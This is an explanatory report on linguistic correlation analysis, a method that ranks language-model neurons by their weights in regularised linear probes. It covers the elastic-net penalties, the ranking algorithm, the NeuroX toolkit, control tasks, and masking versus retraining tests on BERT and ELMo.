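# Linguistic correlation analysis: ranking neurons in language models, and its limits on combined token vectors

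## Neurons, linguistic labels and probes

Linguistic correlation analysis is a method for finding which individual neurons in a language model carry information about a linguistic property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. A researcher runs annotated text through a trained model, records each neuron's value for each word, and trains a linear classifier to predict the annotation from those values. The researcher then ranks the neurons by the size of their weights in the classifier. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues introduced the method in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) for recurrent translation systems and language models, which read a sentence one word at a time. Later work applied it to BERT and similar models.

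The method was designed for labels that belong to single words. Some linguistic facts hold between two words, so the classifier needs both words' vectors as input. Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* and reported that the neuron ranking then works poorly. Evaluating their finding and the method requires some terms from machine learning and linguistics.

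### Tokens, layers and neurons

A tokenizer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The language model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Each layer then takes the vectors from the layer below and computes a new one for each token. From the first layer upwards, the vector also reflects the surrounding words, so the same word gets different vectors in different sentences.

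In this literature, a neuron is one position in such a vector. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) uses this definition even when the vector is the output of a whole transformer block, the standard layer of current language models. An activation is the number that a neuron takes for a given token in a given sentence. In one of the translation models that Dalvi and colleagues studied, neuron 1902 separated third-person present verbs from past-tense ones by taking high positive values on the former, such as "Supports", and high negative values on the latter, such as "misappropriated".

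Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2022), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, define neurons more broadly, counting each output dimension of any component as one. A single attention head (a part of a layer that mixes information between tokens) therefore contributes 64 neurons in BERT-base. The studies of linguistic correlation analysis on BERT mostly count only layer outputs.

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes BERT-base as having 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. An embedding layer of the same width sits below the first layer and adds up three vectors, which represent the token itself, its position, and which of two input sentences it belongs to. Each token therefore has 13 vectors, or 13 × 768 = 9,984 neurons. In *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*, Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2023) join the 13 vectors end to end and give their classifier all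 9,984 numbers for every word. The base versions of XLNet and RoBERTa, two models that appeared soon after BERT, have the same number of layers and the same vector size.

Linguists label words, but tokens are often smaller than words. BERT's tokenizer splits "Mauritians" into four pieces (ma, uri, tian, s), and GPT-2's splits it at different points. Researchers therefore have to choose how to represent the word as a single vector. Durrani and colleagues use the vector of the last piece in both the 2020 and the 2023 study, while Arps and colleagues average the vectors of all the pieces. The choice may well affect a ranking, because the last piece of an English word tends to be its ending, here the plural "s", and endings are informative about parts of speech.

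### The labels on one sentence

Durrani and colleagues illustrate their label sets with the sentence "Musharraf meets Vajpayee in the city of Islamabad". The table follows theirs, with two changes. Proper nouns have their usual tag, NNP, and "city" and "Islamabad" have the semantic tags for concepts and geo-political entities, respectively, from *Towards Universal Semantic Tagging* (Abzianidze and Bos, 2017).

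| Word | Part of speech | Semantic tag | Chunk | CCG supertag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musharraf | NNP | PER | B-NP | NP |
| meets | VBZ | ENS | B-VP | ((S[dcl]\NP)/PP)/NP |
| Vajpayee | NNP | PER | B-NP | NP |
| in | IN | REL | B-PP | PP/NP |
| the | DT | DEF | B-NP | NP/N |
| city | NN | CON | I-NP | N |
| of | IN | REL | B-PP | (NP\NP)/NP |
| Islamabad | NNP | GPE | B-NP | NP |

A part-of-speech tag gives a word's class. The usual English set comes from the Penn Treebank, a corpus with annotated syntax, and has 45 tags. VBZ, for instance, marks a verb in the third person singular present.

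Semantic tags sort words by what they contribute to meaning, a purpose for which part-of-speech tags are often too coarse. Abzianidze and Bos point out that "no" and "every" are both determiners (DT), although they affect a sentence's meaning very differently. Their set has 73 tags. In the example, it labels the two people PER and the city of Islamabad GPE, while all three have the part-of-speech tag NNP.

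A chunk is a short phrase that does not overlap with any other. Tjong Kim Sang and Buchholz (2000), in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2000 Shared Task*, set the convention of labeling the first word of a chunk B, any later word in it I, and a word outside all chunks O. In the phrase "in the city", "in" is a prepositional chunk by itself because "the city" is a separate noun-phrase chunk. Arps and colleagues use a variant with four position labels, for the beginning, inside and end of a phrase and for phrases of one word. Their "simple" chunking task is to predict the position alone, and their "detailed" task is to predict both the position and the type of phrase.

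CCG supertags come from combinatory categorial grammar, a theory in which a word's label specifies what the word combines with. "The" has the label NP/N, which means it takes a noun on its right to form a noun phrase. The label of "meets" is read from the outside in. The verb first takes a noun phrase on its right (Vajpayee), then a prepositional phrase on its right (in the city of Islamabad), and finally a noun phrase on its left (Musharraf) to form a declarative sentence. Such a label is hard to predict from a single word's vector unless the vector reflects much of the surrounding sentence.

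Each of these labels applies to a single word, whereas a phrase-structure tree describes the whole sentence as phrases nested inside phrases. In the example, the sentence (S) divides into the noun phrase "Musharraf" and a verb phrase (VP) containing everything else. The verb phrase consists of "meets", "Vajpayee" and the prepositional phrase "in the city of Islamabad", which contains smaller phrases. The lowest common ancestor of two words is the lowest node in the tree that is above both. For "the" and "city" it is a noun phrase, for "meets" and "city" the verb phrase, and for "Musharraf" and "city" the sentence node. Arps and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the label of this node, out of 28 possible labels, for pairs of tokens. If a pair consists of the same token twice, the label is that of the lowest phrase above it, which for "meets" is VP.

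They preferred phrase-structure trees to the more common dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on, because phrase-structure trees contain more word groupings. In the Penn Treebank, 97% of the groupings in the dependency version also occur in the phrase-structure version, but only 54% of the phrase-structure groupings occur in the dependency version.

### What a probe can show

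A probe is a classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to predict a label, while the model stays frozen. In a linear probe, every label has one weight per neuron. For each label, the probe multiplies each neuron's activation by its weight and adds up the products, then picks the label with the highest total. With 9,984 neurons and 45 part-of-speech tags, the probe has 449,280 weights, which linguistic correlation analysis uses to rank the neurons.

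High accuracy shows that a weighted sum of activations is enough to recover the label, but not how the probe recovers it. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) notes that the probe could learn that the vector for "walk" goes with the tag "verb", and so memorise a dictionary without learning anything about the word's role in the sentence. When Dalvi and colleagues used such a dictionary, giving every English word its most frequent tag, they were right 91.6% of the time, nearly as often as their probe on a translation model's activations (93.5%).

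Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, stated the difficulty in general terms. If a vector preserves all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it, and its accuracy then reflects the probe more than the model. Their remedy was the control task. Take each word type in the vocabulary (every occurrence of "walk" belongs to one type) and draw a random label for it from the real tag set, with the real frequencies. Give that label to the word wherever it occurs, and train the same kind of probe on the result. Random labels follow no grammar, so the probe can only succeed by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

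selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested this on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model that preceded BERT. A linear probe tagged parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer had nearly the same tagging accuracy, 97.3%, but scored 92.8% on the control task's random labels, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised that probe's selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of tagging accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to regularize such probes, did not reliably help. These results favour linear probes, which the ranking method needs anyway because it measures neurons' importance directly from the probe's weights.

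Selectivity has its own weakness, because the label in a control task depends on the word's identity, which a model's vectors also encode. A high control score can therefore come from the vectors as well as from the probe's capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers supports this. From ELMo's first layer to its second, tagging accuracy fell from 97.2% to 96.6% but selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4, and they suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes the objection more strongly. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on randomly assigned tags, which would usually mean it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments indicated the opposite.

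Selectivity scores are also hard to compare across tasks. For tasks on pairs of words, Arps and colleagues assigned a random label to each pair of word types. There are far more pairs than words, so memorising the labels is harder and selectivity is higher, at 59.9 for lowest common ancestors in RoBERTa against 16.9 for simple chunking. Most of that gap may be unrelated to syntax.

Researchers nonetheless still use the control task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as the baseline for interpreting a probe's accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In that setting, a probe's accuracy might merely reflect how far along a chain of reasoning a vector comes from, so one of the paper's controls assigns the random labels to positions instead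 of words.

To find out whether a model uses the information that a probe finds, researchers have to change the model's activations and observe its output, because control tasks cannot settle this question.

### From whole vectors to single neurons

Most early probing studies treated a layer's vector as a unit. They could show that a model's middle layers hold more syntactic information than the first, but not whether ten neurons or several thousand held it, or whether many neurons held the same information. Researchers' main scientific reason for studying single neurons was to answer these questions about location and redundancy.

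Researchers also hoped that engineers might make models smaller by removing neurons that matter little. But switching off an unimportant neuron in a lower layer also disturbs the important ones above it, as Durrani and colleagues noted in 2020. Another hope was to steer a model's output. Dalvi and colleagues mention the choice between the German pronouns "Sie" and "du", and gender bias in translation. In preliminary experiments, they could control whether a translation came out in the present or past tense by changing the activations of verb-tense neurons.

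Their 2018 paper, which many later papers cite by its 2019 conference date, came from the Qatar Computing Research Institute and MIT. It covered a two-layer translation model and a language model, both recurrent. The same group released software for the method at about the same time. Dalvi, Nortonsmith and colleagues (2018), in *NeuroX*, describe it as a graphical tool for ranking neurons, viewing them and switching them off. The 2020 study moved to pretrained models (BERT, XLNet and two versions of ELMo) and automated the choice of the probe's settings, which the group had previously made by hand. The 2023 journal version added RoBERTa and multilingual models. In the same year, Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani (2023), in *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models*, presented a rebuilt toolkit that includes linguistic correlation analysis and several rival ranking methods.

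Researchers have since shifted their attention from individual neurons to methods that train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate information that the original model spreads over many neurons. *ConceptTracer* (2026) describes the analysis of individual neurons as underexplored by comparison.

The 2023 journal article uses "LCA" for linguistic correlation analysis, but Arps and colleagues, who apply that method, use it for lowest common ancestor. This report therefore spells out both terms from here on.

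## From activations to a ranked list of neurons

Dalvi and colleagues got labelled text for linguistic correlation analysis by running automatic part-of-speech taggers over 20,000 sentences from their translation systems' training data, so their probes learned to reproduce the taggers' output, including its mistakes. In 2020, Durrani and colleagues instead used standard annotated corpora for BERT and the other pretrained models, with training sets ranging from 8,881 sentences for chunking to 39,101 for CCG supertags.

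The activations form a matrix with one row per word and one column per neuron. After storing this matrix, the researcher no longer needs the language model. The probe receives one row at a time, so it can use information about neighbouring words only if that row already contains it.

### Training the probe

The probe is a multiclass logistic regression, which converts the labels' weighted sums into probabilities. With z_i for the activations of word i and θ_l for the weights of label l, the formula is

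P(l | z_i) = exp(θ_l · z_i) / Σ_l′ exp(θ_l′ · z_i)

Suppose there are two labels and their sums are 2 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Training looks for the weights θ that make the following loss as small as possible:

L(θ) = −Σ_i log P(l_i | z_i) + λ1 Σ|θ| + λ2 Σθ²

The part with the logarithm is the cross-entropy. In the example, it adds 0.13 to the loss if the correct label is the one with probability 0.88, and 2.13 if it is the other label. The rest of the formula is the elastic net, which penalises large weights. The L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights and the L2 penalty adds up their squares, while the constants λ1 and λ2 set how much each penalty counts. Durrani and colleagues minimise the loss by gradient descent, with ten passes over the data in batches of 512 words.

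Penalties are a common way to stop a classifier from fitting noise. Here they also serve to shape the ranking, because the ranking comes from the weights and changes when a penalty moves weight from one neuron to another.

Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, introduced the combined penalty for linear regression. If the predictors are uncorrelated, its effect has an exact formula. The L1 penalty subtracts λ1/2 from the size of each weight, or sets the weight to zero if its size is less than λ1/2. The L2 penalty then divides what remains by 1 + λ2. With λ1 = 2 and λ2 = 1, a weight of 3 becomes 1 and a weight of 0.8 becomes 0. So for neurons uncorrelated with any others, the L1 penalty determines which weights become zero, and the L2 penalty shrinks the rest by the same factor, which doesn't change their order. Logistic regression has no formula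 this simple, but the penalties work in much the same way.

The L1 and L2 penalties treat correlated neurons differently. Take two neurons whose activations are always equal, and suppose their weights in the probe must sum to 0.6. The L1 penalty is proportional to 0.6 however the two share the weight. The L2 penalty is proportional to 0.36 if one neuron has all the weight and to 0.18 if each has half, so it favours an even split. With the L1 penalty alone, a method known as the lasso, nothing determines the split. Zou and Hastie observe that the lasso tends to select one variable from a highly correlated group, and that the choice is arbitrary. One of two equally informative neurons could therefore rank near the top and the other near the bottom.

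Dalvi and colleagues chose the elastic net because they expected some neurons to specialise in a property and others to carry it as a group. Earlier work on single neurons had used the L1 (lasso) penalty alone. According to *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023), this penalty suits a search for a few specialised neurons because it drives most weights to zero. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) still uses it, comparing neurons selected by lasso probes with random ones in Llama and Gemma models.

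The group's own software, NeuroX, minimises a slightly different loss from the one printed above, which matters to anyone who wants to reproduce a ranking. NeuroX averages the cross-entropy over the words in a batch, whereas the printed formula sums it over all words. On 100,000 words, the same λ1 would therefore give the L1 penalty 100,000 times less weight relative to the cross-entropy in the printed formula than in the software. The software also takes the square root of the L2 penalty. According to a comment in the code, this makes no difference because λ2 rescales the penalty anyway. Varying λ2 does give the same range of probes either way, but a particular value of λ2 will generally give a different probe with the square root than without it.

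### Choosing the strength of the penalties

In 2018, Dalvi and colleagues chose λ1 and λ2 by hand. They trained probes for English part-of-speech tagging with nine values of each, from 0 to 1, and compared the accuracies. Part of their grid looks like this:

| | λ2 = 0 | λ2 = 0.00001 | λ2 = 0.001 | λ2 = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ1 = 0 | 94.01% | 94.01% | 93.71% | 80.51% |
| λ1 = 0.00001 | 93.41% | 93.40% | 93.09% | 80.31% |
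| λ1 = 0.001 | 82.80% | 82.80% | 82.71% | 67.00% |
| λ1 = 0.1 | 14.30% | 14.30% | 14.30% | 14.30% |

The L1 penalty lowers accuracy far more than an L2 penalty with the same constant. At λ1 = 0.1, accuracy is 14.30% in every column, presumably because the weights are all close to zero and the probe gives every word the same tag.

The constants can't be chosen by accuracy alone, since the probe without penalties is the most accurate. Dalvi and colleagues wanted the strongest sparsity and grouping they could get without losing much accuracy. They set both constants to 0.00001, which lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, and used these values in all their other experiments. The L2 penalty may have done little to spread weight over correlated neurons, since with λ1 at 0.00001, raising λ2 from 0 to 0.00001 changed accuracy by only a hundredth of a point.

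Durrani and colleagues found the manual choice "cumbersome and error-prone", and in 2020 replaced it with a score for each pair of values:

S(λ1, λ2) = α(A_top − A_bottom) − β(A_unregularised − A_regularised)

To compute S for a pair of penalties, they train a probe with those penalties, rank the neurons, and run a masking test, which sets all but the chosen neurons to zero and rescores the probe without retraining it. A_top is the probe's accuracy with only the top 20% of neurons left, and A_bottom is its accuracy with only the bottom 20%. A_regularised is its accuracy with all neurons, and A_unregularised is the accuracy of a probe trained without penalties. α and β are both 0.5. The search keeps the pair of penalties with the highest S.

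Suppose one pair of values gives 90% accuracy with the top neurons and 20% with the bottom ones, and lowers overall accuracy by one point. Its score is 0.5 × 70 − 0.5 × 1 = 34.5. A pair that gives 70% and 30% with no loss of overall accuracy scores 20. Because α and β are equal, losing a point of overall accuracy still raises the score if the gap between top and bottom grows by more than a point. This gap is often tens of points, so the score can favour fairly strong penalties. A strong L1 penalty concentrates the weight on few neurons, and a probe with most of its weight in its top 20% of neurons loses little accuracy when the rest are set to zero.

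The search produced very different values for different tasks. For part-of-speech and semantic tags in BERT, it picked λ1 = 0.001 and λ2 = 0.01, which are 100 and 1,000 times the values Dalvi and colleagues had used. For CCG supertags, it picked λ1 = 0.00001 and λ2 = 0.000001. On the 2018 grid, the pair 0.001 and 0.01 had lowered accuracy by 12 points. The models differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but using one setting for all tasks seems to have been a poor choice.

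Durrani and colleagues use the score to select the penalties under which the masking test best separates top from bottom neurons. They then present a masking test, again with 20% of the neurons, as evidence that the ranking is correct. Some of the separation they report must therefore come from this selection.

In the 2023 journal version, Durrani and colleagues give two different methods for computing S. The text still describes masking, but the pseudocode sets the unwanted neurons to zero and then trains a new probe on the rest, which amounts to a retraining test. The results differ greatly because a new probe can make good use of neurons that the old one barely used. In the 2018 results for English tagging on the translation model, the top and bottom 20% of neurons were 62.6 points apart after masking and only 4.0 points apart after retraining. If S used retraining, a small loss of overall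 accuracy could easily outweigh the whole difference between top and bottom, and the search would tend to choose weaker penalties.

The search is also the slowest part of the method. Trying every percentage of neurons with every pair of penalties would take too long, so Durrani and colleagues fix the percentage at 20 while they look for the penalties, and vary it afterwards. Even so, the complete procedure took an average of 12 hours on one graphics card in 2020, ranging from 3 hours for part-of-speech tags in ELMo to 18 hours for CCG supertags in BERT.

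### Building the ranking

To rank neurons for a single label, the researcher sorts them by the absolute value of their weights for that label, from largest to smallest. The signs do not matter because a neuron can also be informative by making a label less likely. For example, if high activations of some neuron make "noun" much less likely, its weight for nouns is large and negative.

A task such as part-of-speech tagging has dozens of labels, however, and each gives its own order. The algorithm merges them with the help of each label's weight mass, the sum of its absolute weights. It works as follows:

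1. Set p to a small percentage, such as 1%.
2. For each label, go down its sorted list and take the fewest neurons whose weights add up to at least p% of that label's weight mass.
3. Pool the neurons taken for all the labels.
4. Append to the ranking those neurons in the pool that are not yet in it.
5. Raise p and repeat from step 2, until p reaches 100%.

In an example with four neurons and two labels, the weights of neurons 1 to 4 are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 for nouns, and 0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 for verbs. Each label then has a weight mass of 1.

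| p | Taken for nouns | Taken for verbs | New in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 60% | 1 | 4 | 1 and 4 |
| 61% to 70% | 1, 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 71% to 90% | 1, 2 | 4, 2 | none |
| 91% to 100% | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 2, 3 | 3 |

Neuron 1 has 60% of the noun mass and neuron 4 has 70% of the verb mass, so both enter at the first step. Neuron 2 enters when p passes 60%, because neuron 1 no longer suffices for nouns. Neuron 3 enters only when p passes 90%. The ranking is 1 and 4, then 2, then 3.

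The procedure does not rank neurons 1 and 4 relative to each other. Both enter in the same step, and although neuron 4 has the larger weight, the algorithm does not compare weights across labels. The NeuroX documentation describes the order within a step as arbitrary. In its example, neurons 2, 52 and 134 enter at 1% of the weight mass and neurons 4, 123, 130 and 567 at 2%. Every neuron in the 1% group ranks above every neuron in the 2% group, but the order within each group is not informative. The software also returns the positions at which each step begins, and smaller steps produce smaller groups.

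Smaller steps do not help at the top of the list, though, because the software begins at p = 0, where it takes the heaviest neuron for every label. For part-of-speech tagging, this first group can have over 40 neurons. For the 1,272 supertags in the 2020 data, it could in principle have 1,272, or 13% of all the neurons in BERT-base, although many labels probably share their heaviest neuron. A "top ten" for a whole tag set may therefore be ten neurons from a larger group with equal rank. The list for a single label does not have this problem because it ranks neurons exactly by weight.

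Because p is a percentage of each label's own weight mass, a rare label influences the ranking as much as a common one. The heaviest neurons for foreign words enter the list as early as those for nouns. Accuracy is measured over words, a large share of which are nouns, so the ranking does not directly select the neurons that would keep accuracy highest. In 2023, Durrani and colleagues added a simpler method to their comparison, which selects neurons by the magnitude of their weights without this label-by-label procedure.

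To study a single label, Dalvi and colleagues stop the procedure at the first 25% of the label's weight mass. They call the neurons that make up this share the label's salient neurons, and count them to measure how widely a property is spread over the model. In the example, nouns and verbs have one salient neuron each. The 25% cut-off is a convention, and a different one would give different counts.

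### Finding the smallest sufficient set

A ranking alone does not determine how many neurons a task needs, so Durrani and colleagues added a procedure for that in 2020. They first train a probe, called the oracle, on all the neurons and rank the neurons by its weights. They then train a new probe on the top 1%, another on the top 2%, and so on, until the accuracy comes within a threshold δ of the oracle's. In 2020 they set δ to 0.5 points, and also tried 2 points for readers who would accept slightly lower accuracy for more efficiency. In 2023 they set it to 1 point.

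The final set of neurons is "minimal" only in that it is the shortest stretch from the top of this particular ranking that passes the threshold, to the nearest percent. A smaller set might do as well, but nobody can check every set, since the 9,984 neurons of BERT-base have 2^9,984 subsets. An older statistical method builds up a set by adding the best remaining variable at each step. Durrani and colleagues rejected it as infeasible for this many neurons, because each step requires training a new model to find the next variable. Reading the order off one trained probe avoids this retraining, but the ranking then takes no account of which neurons have already been chosen. If the top of the list contains several near-copies of the same neuron, the procedure will keep them all.

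The 2023 pseudocode differs from the prose here too. It adds one neuron at a time instead of 1%, so BERT-base could require thousands of probes instead of at most a hundred. Its stopping rule is also wrong as printed. The loop ends when the number of selected neurons is smaller than the total, or when the accuracy is close enough to the oracle's. One neuron is fewer than BERT-base's 9,984, so the loop would always end after its first round. The first condition presumably should end the search when the neurons run out.

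### A weight is not a correlation

Despite its name, linguistic correlation analysis ranks neurons by their weights in a probe, not by their correlation coefficients with a label. To compute such a coefficient for nouns, one would assign 1 to every noun in the text and 0 to every other word, then correlate these values with the neuron's activations. The result would depend only on that neuron and that label, and doubling all the neuron's activations would not change it. A probe weight also depends on the other neurons in the probe, and it changes with the scale of the neuron's activations.

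A neuron's weight depends on all the other neurons, because the probe uses them together. Suppose neuron A's activation is high for nouns but includes unrelated noise, and neuron B's activation is exactly that noise. Subtracting B from A leaves a clean signal for nouns, so a good probe will give B a large negative weight. B will then rank near the top for nouns although its correlation with them is zero. Conversely, a neuron that tracks nouns quite well can get almost no weight if another neuron tracks them better. A high rank means that the neuron was useful to this probe alongside the others, which is weaker evidence about the neuron itself than a reader may assume from the method's name.

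A neuron's weight also depends on the scale of its activations. If one neuron's activations range from −10 to 10 and another's from −1 to 1, the first needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect on the sum, so sorting by weight puts it lower. But the penalties are lower for small weights, so training tends to make the probe rely more on neurons with a wide range. Statisticians usually remove the problem by first rescaling every variable to the same spread, as Zou and Hastie do. The NeuroX training function doesn't rescale the activations, so unless the researcher does so beforehand, a neuron's rank partly reflects its range.

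Even the weights for a single label have a meaning only in relation to those for the other labels. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent*, point out that adding the same amount to a neuron's weight for every label leaves all the probabilities unchanged. With two labels, weights of 0.6 for nouns and 0 for verbs give the same predictions as 0.3 and −0.3, or as 0 and −0.6. Yet they lead to different rankings, because in one case the neuron matters for nouns alone and in another for verbs alone. The data cannot decide between them, so the penalties do. The L2 penalty is smallest for 0.3 and −0.3, and a fully trained two-label probe would in fact give every neuron equal and opposite weights. (The weights in the four-neuron example above do not have this form, but they make for easy arithmetic.)

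Zou and Hastie show that, in linear regression with rescaled variables, a very strong L2 penalty makes the elastic net treat each variable as if it were the only one. Apart from the overall shrinkage, each variable's weight then depends only on its own correlation with the outcome, less a fixed amount for the L1 penalty. Raising λ2 therefore moves the weights from a joint fit toward separate correlations. At the λ2 of 0.00001 that Dalvi and colleagues used, the weights were probably very close to a joint fit, given how little the penalty changed the accuracy.

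### Cross-model correlation analysis

The 2018 paper also introduced a similarly named method, cross-model correlation analysis, which does use correlation coefficients. It needs no labels or probe. It is meant to find the neurons that matter to the model's own task, such as translation, whether or not they correspond to anything in linguistics. Dalvi and colleagues explain on their conference poster that linguistic correlation analysis may miss some of these neurons.

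The idea is that separately trained models will tend to develop similar neurons for whatever is important. Dalvi and colleagues split their training text into three equal parts and trained one model on each, with identical settings but different random starting weights. They then ran the same evaluation text through all three and recorded every neuron's activation for each word. For a neuron with activations a_t and another with activations b_t, where t runs over the words and ā and b̄ are the averages, the Pearson correlation coefficient is

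ρ(a, b) = Σ_t (a_t − ā)(b_t − b̄) / √(Σ_t (a_t − ā)² · Σ_t (b_t − b̄)²)

The correlation coefficient between two neurons' activations is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. A neuron's score is its highest coefficient with any neuron in either of the other two models. The ranking lists neurons from highest score to lowest.

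The scale of a neuron's activations does not affect this score, and neither do the other neurons in the same model, so two copies of a neuron get the same score, whereas a probe might divide the weight between them. The score does not show what a neuron encodes, so the researcher has to find out by looking at the words that activate it. Simpler statistics from one model cannot replace the score. When Dalvi and colleagues ranked neurons by variance or by distance from the mean, fewer than 10% of the top 50 were also in the cross-model top 50.

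The method requires several models trained in the same way. This was practical for two-layer networks in 2018 but is much less so for large pretrained models, which may be why the group's later studies of BERT and its relatives rely on linguistic correlation analysis. The two methods partly agree. When Dalvi and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a word stands at the beginning, middle or end of its sentence, the probe's top neurons were also near the top of the cross-model ranking.

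## Testing a ranking against random neurons

Nobody knows in advance which neurons of a language model carry information about nouns, so researchers test a ranking indirectly. They keep some of the neurons, discard the rest, and measure how accurately a probe still predicts the labels. If the ranking is good, the probe should be more accurate with neurons from the top of the list than with the same number from the bottom or chosen at random. Dalvi and colleagues ran this comparison in two ways in 2018 and got very different results.

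### Masking and retraining

In the masking test, which also guides the choice of penalties, the researcher zeroes all but the chosen neurons in the test data and scores the original probe again. In the retraining test, the researcher deletes the other neurons and trains a new probe on the chosen ones. For masking, NeuroX has a function that returns a matrix of the original size with zeros outside the chosen columns. For retraining, it has another that returns a smaller matrix with only those columns.

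The masking test measures how much the existing probe relied on the chosen neurons, while the retraining test measures how much a probe could recover from them. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which two neurons, A and B, both have an activation of 1 for nouns and 0 for other words, and a probe puts all its weight on A. Masking A ruins the probe. Masking B has no effect, yet a new probe trained on B alone is as accurate as the original.

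Jiang found this pattern in small trained networks that track a running quantity, such as whether a string of bits has so far contained an odd number of ones. After deleting the direction a probe had used, Jiang trained a new probe on the remaining activations, and it recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. In one network, accuracy was 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 after.

The masking test is a partly circular check on linguistic correlation analysis, because the ranking and the probe's predictions come from the same weights. The lowest-ranked neurons have small weights, so a probe left with only those neurons has little to add up, whatever the language model encodes. The ranking could still fail the test, for instance if the weight were spread so evenly that the top fifth of the neurons had little more weight than any other fifth. But passing the test mainly shows that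 the ranking describes the probe correctly.

Masking can also lower accuracy without removing any information, because zero is not always a neutral value. If a neuron's average activation is 5 and its weight for nouns is 0.2, it adds about 1 to the noun total for every word, and the rest of the probe has adjusted to that during training. Setting the neuron to zero removes this amount and makes the probe less likely to predict nouns. A retrained probe can correct for the shift.

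Both tests change only the probe's input. The language model itself runs as usual, so neither test can show whether it uses the neurons.

### Top against bottom in 2018

Dalvi and colleagues applied both tests to the 2,000 neurons of a translation model's encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, and to a language model trained on the same side of the text. They scored the probes on about 4,000 sentences. These are the accuracies for English part-of-speech tagging, in percent:

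| Model and test | All | Top 10% | Bottom 10% | Top 20% | Bottom 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model, masking | 93.5 | 69.8 | 15.8 | 84.1 | 21.5 |
| Translation model, retraining | 93.5 | 89.1 | 80.6 | 91.2 | 87.2 |
| Language model, masking | 92.9 | 54.2 | 18.4 | 72.4 | 24.7 |
| Language model, retraining | 92.9 | 85.8 | 62.4 | 89.4 | 79.2 |

With only the bottom 10% of the translation model's neurons left, the masked probe is right 15.8% of the time. Probes on the same task reached 14.3% when very strong penalties had flattened their weights, so the original probe gets almost nothing from these 200 neurons. Yet a new probe trained on the same 200 neurons reaches 80.6%, only 8.5 points less than one trained on the top 10%. The bottom neurons therefore contain much of the information, although the original probe did not need it.

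Dalvi and colleagues took the masking results as proof that the ranking was correct. They took the retraining results as a sign that the information is spread across many neurons, with more of it in the top-ranked ones.

The bottom neurons could reach 80.6% without encoding much grammar. Giving every English word its most frequent tag scored 91.6% on this task, so neurons that identify words only roughly could still score around 80%. Even the top 10% and top 20% of neurons score slightly below the 91.6% baseline after retraining.

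The gap after retraining also differs a lot between models. Averaged over part-of-speech tagging in three languages and semantic tagging in English, the top 10% of neurons beat the bottom 10% by 12.8 points in the translation models and by 25.5 points in the language models. In the German language model, the top neurons reached 87.2% accuracy and the bottom neurons 41.7%, so a retraining test can separate the two groups when the bottom neurons hold little information about the task. Dalvi and colleagues speculate that translation models distribute information more widely, but add that the difference may instead come from the architecture, because their translation models read the sentence in both directions and their language models in only one. A model that reads in one direction presumably also has half as many neurons, so 10% of them would be 100 instead of 200, which would give a new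 probe less information to use.

### Masking with a random baseline

A random set of neurons is a stronger baseline than the bottom of the ranking, because the bottom consists of the neurons that the probe used least. A random fifth of BERT's 9,984 neurons will include about 400 from the top fifth of the ranking.

Durrani and colleagues added this random baseline in 2020. They ran the masking test with 20% of the neurons on four models and averaged each score over three runs. For BERT, the accuracies were as follows:

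| Task | All | Top 20% | Random 20% | Bottom 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 96.0 | 90.2 | 28.5 | 16.9 |
| Semantic tags | 92.1 | 84.3 | 64.3 | 59.0 |
| Chunking | 95.0 | 89.0 | 75.8 | 66.8 |
| CCG supertags | 92.2 | 75.1 | 71.1 | 59.1 |

The top-ranked neurons outperform random ones by a wide margin on parts of speech, but by only 4 points on CCG supertags, which reflect the structure of much of the sentence. On supertags, the probe loses 17 points even when it keeps the top fifth of the neurons. The next table gives the lead of the top neurons over random ones, in percentage points, for all four models. Transformer-ELMo is a version of ELMo with transformer layers instead of recurrent ones.

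| Task | BERT | XLNet | Transformer-ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 61.7 | 34.1 | 43.6 | 52.2 |
| Semantic tags | 20.0 | 18.6 | 18.0 | 5.4 |
| Chunking | 13.2 | 13.9 | 8.2 | 12.3 |
| CCG supertags | 4.0 | 12.8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

In the three transformers, the top neurons' lead shrinks from each row to the next. The most extreme case is Transformer-ELMo, which scores 71.3% on CCG supertags with its top neurons, 68.2% with random ones and 67.1% with the bottom ones, so the order of the ranking hardly matters there. ELMo doesn't follow this pattern, since its lead is smallest on semantic tags and is 27 points on supertags.

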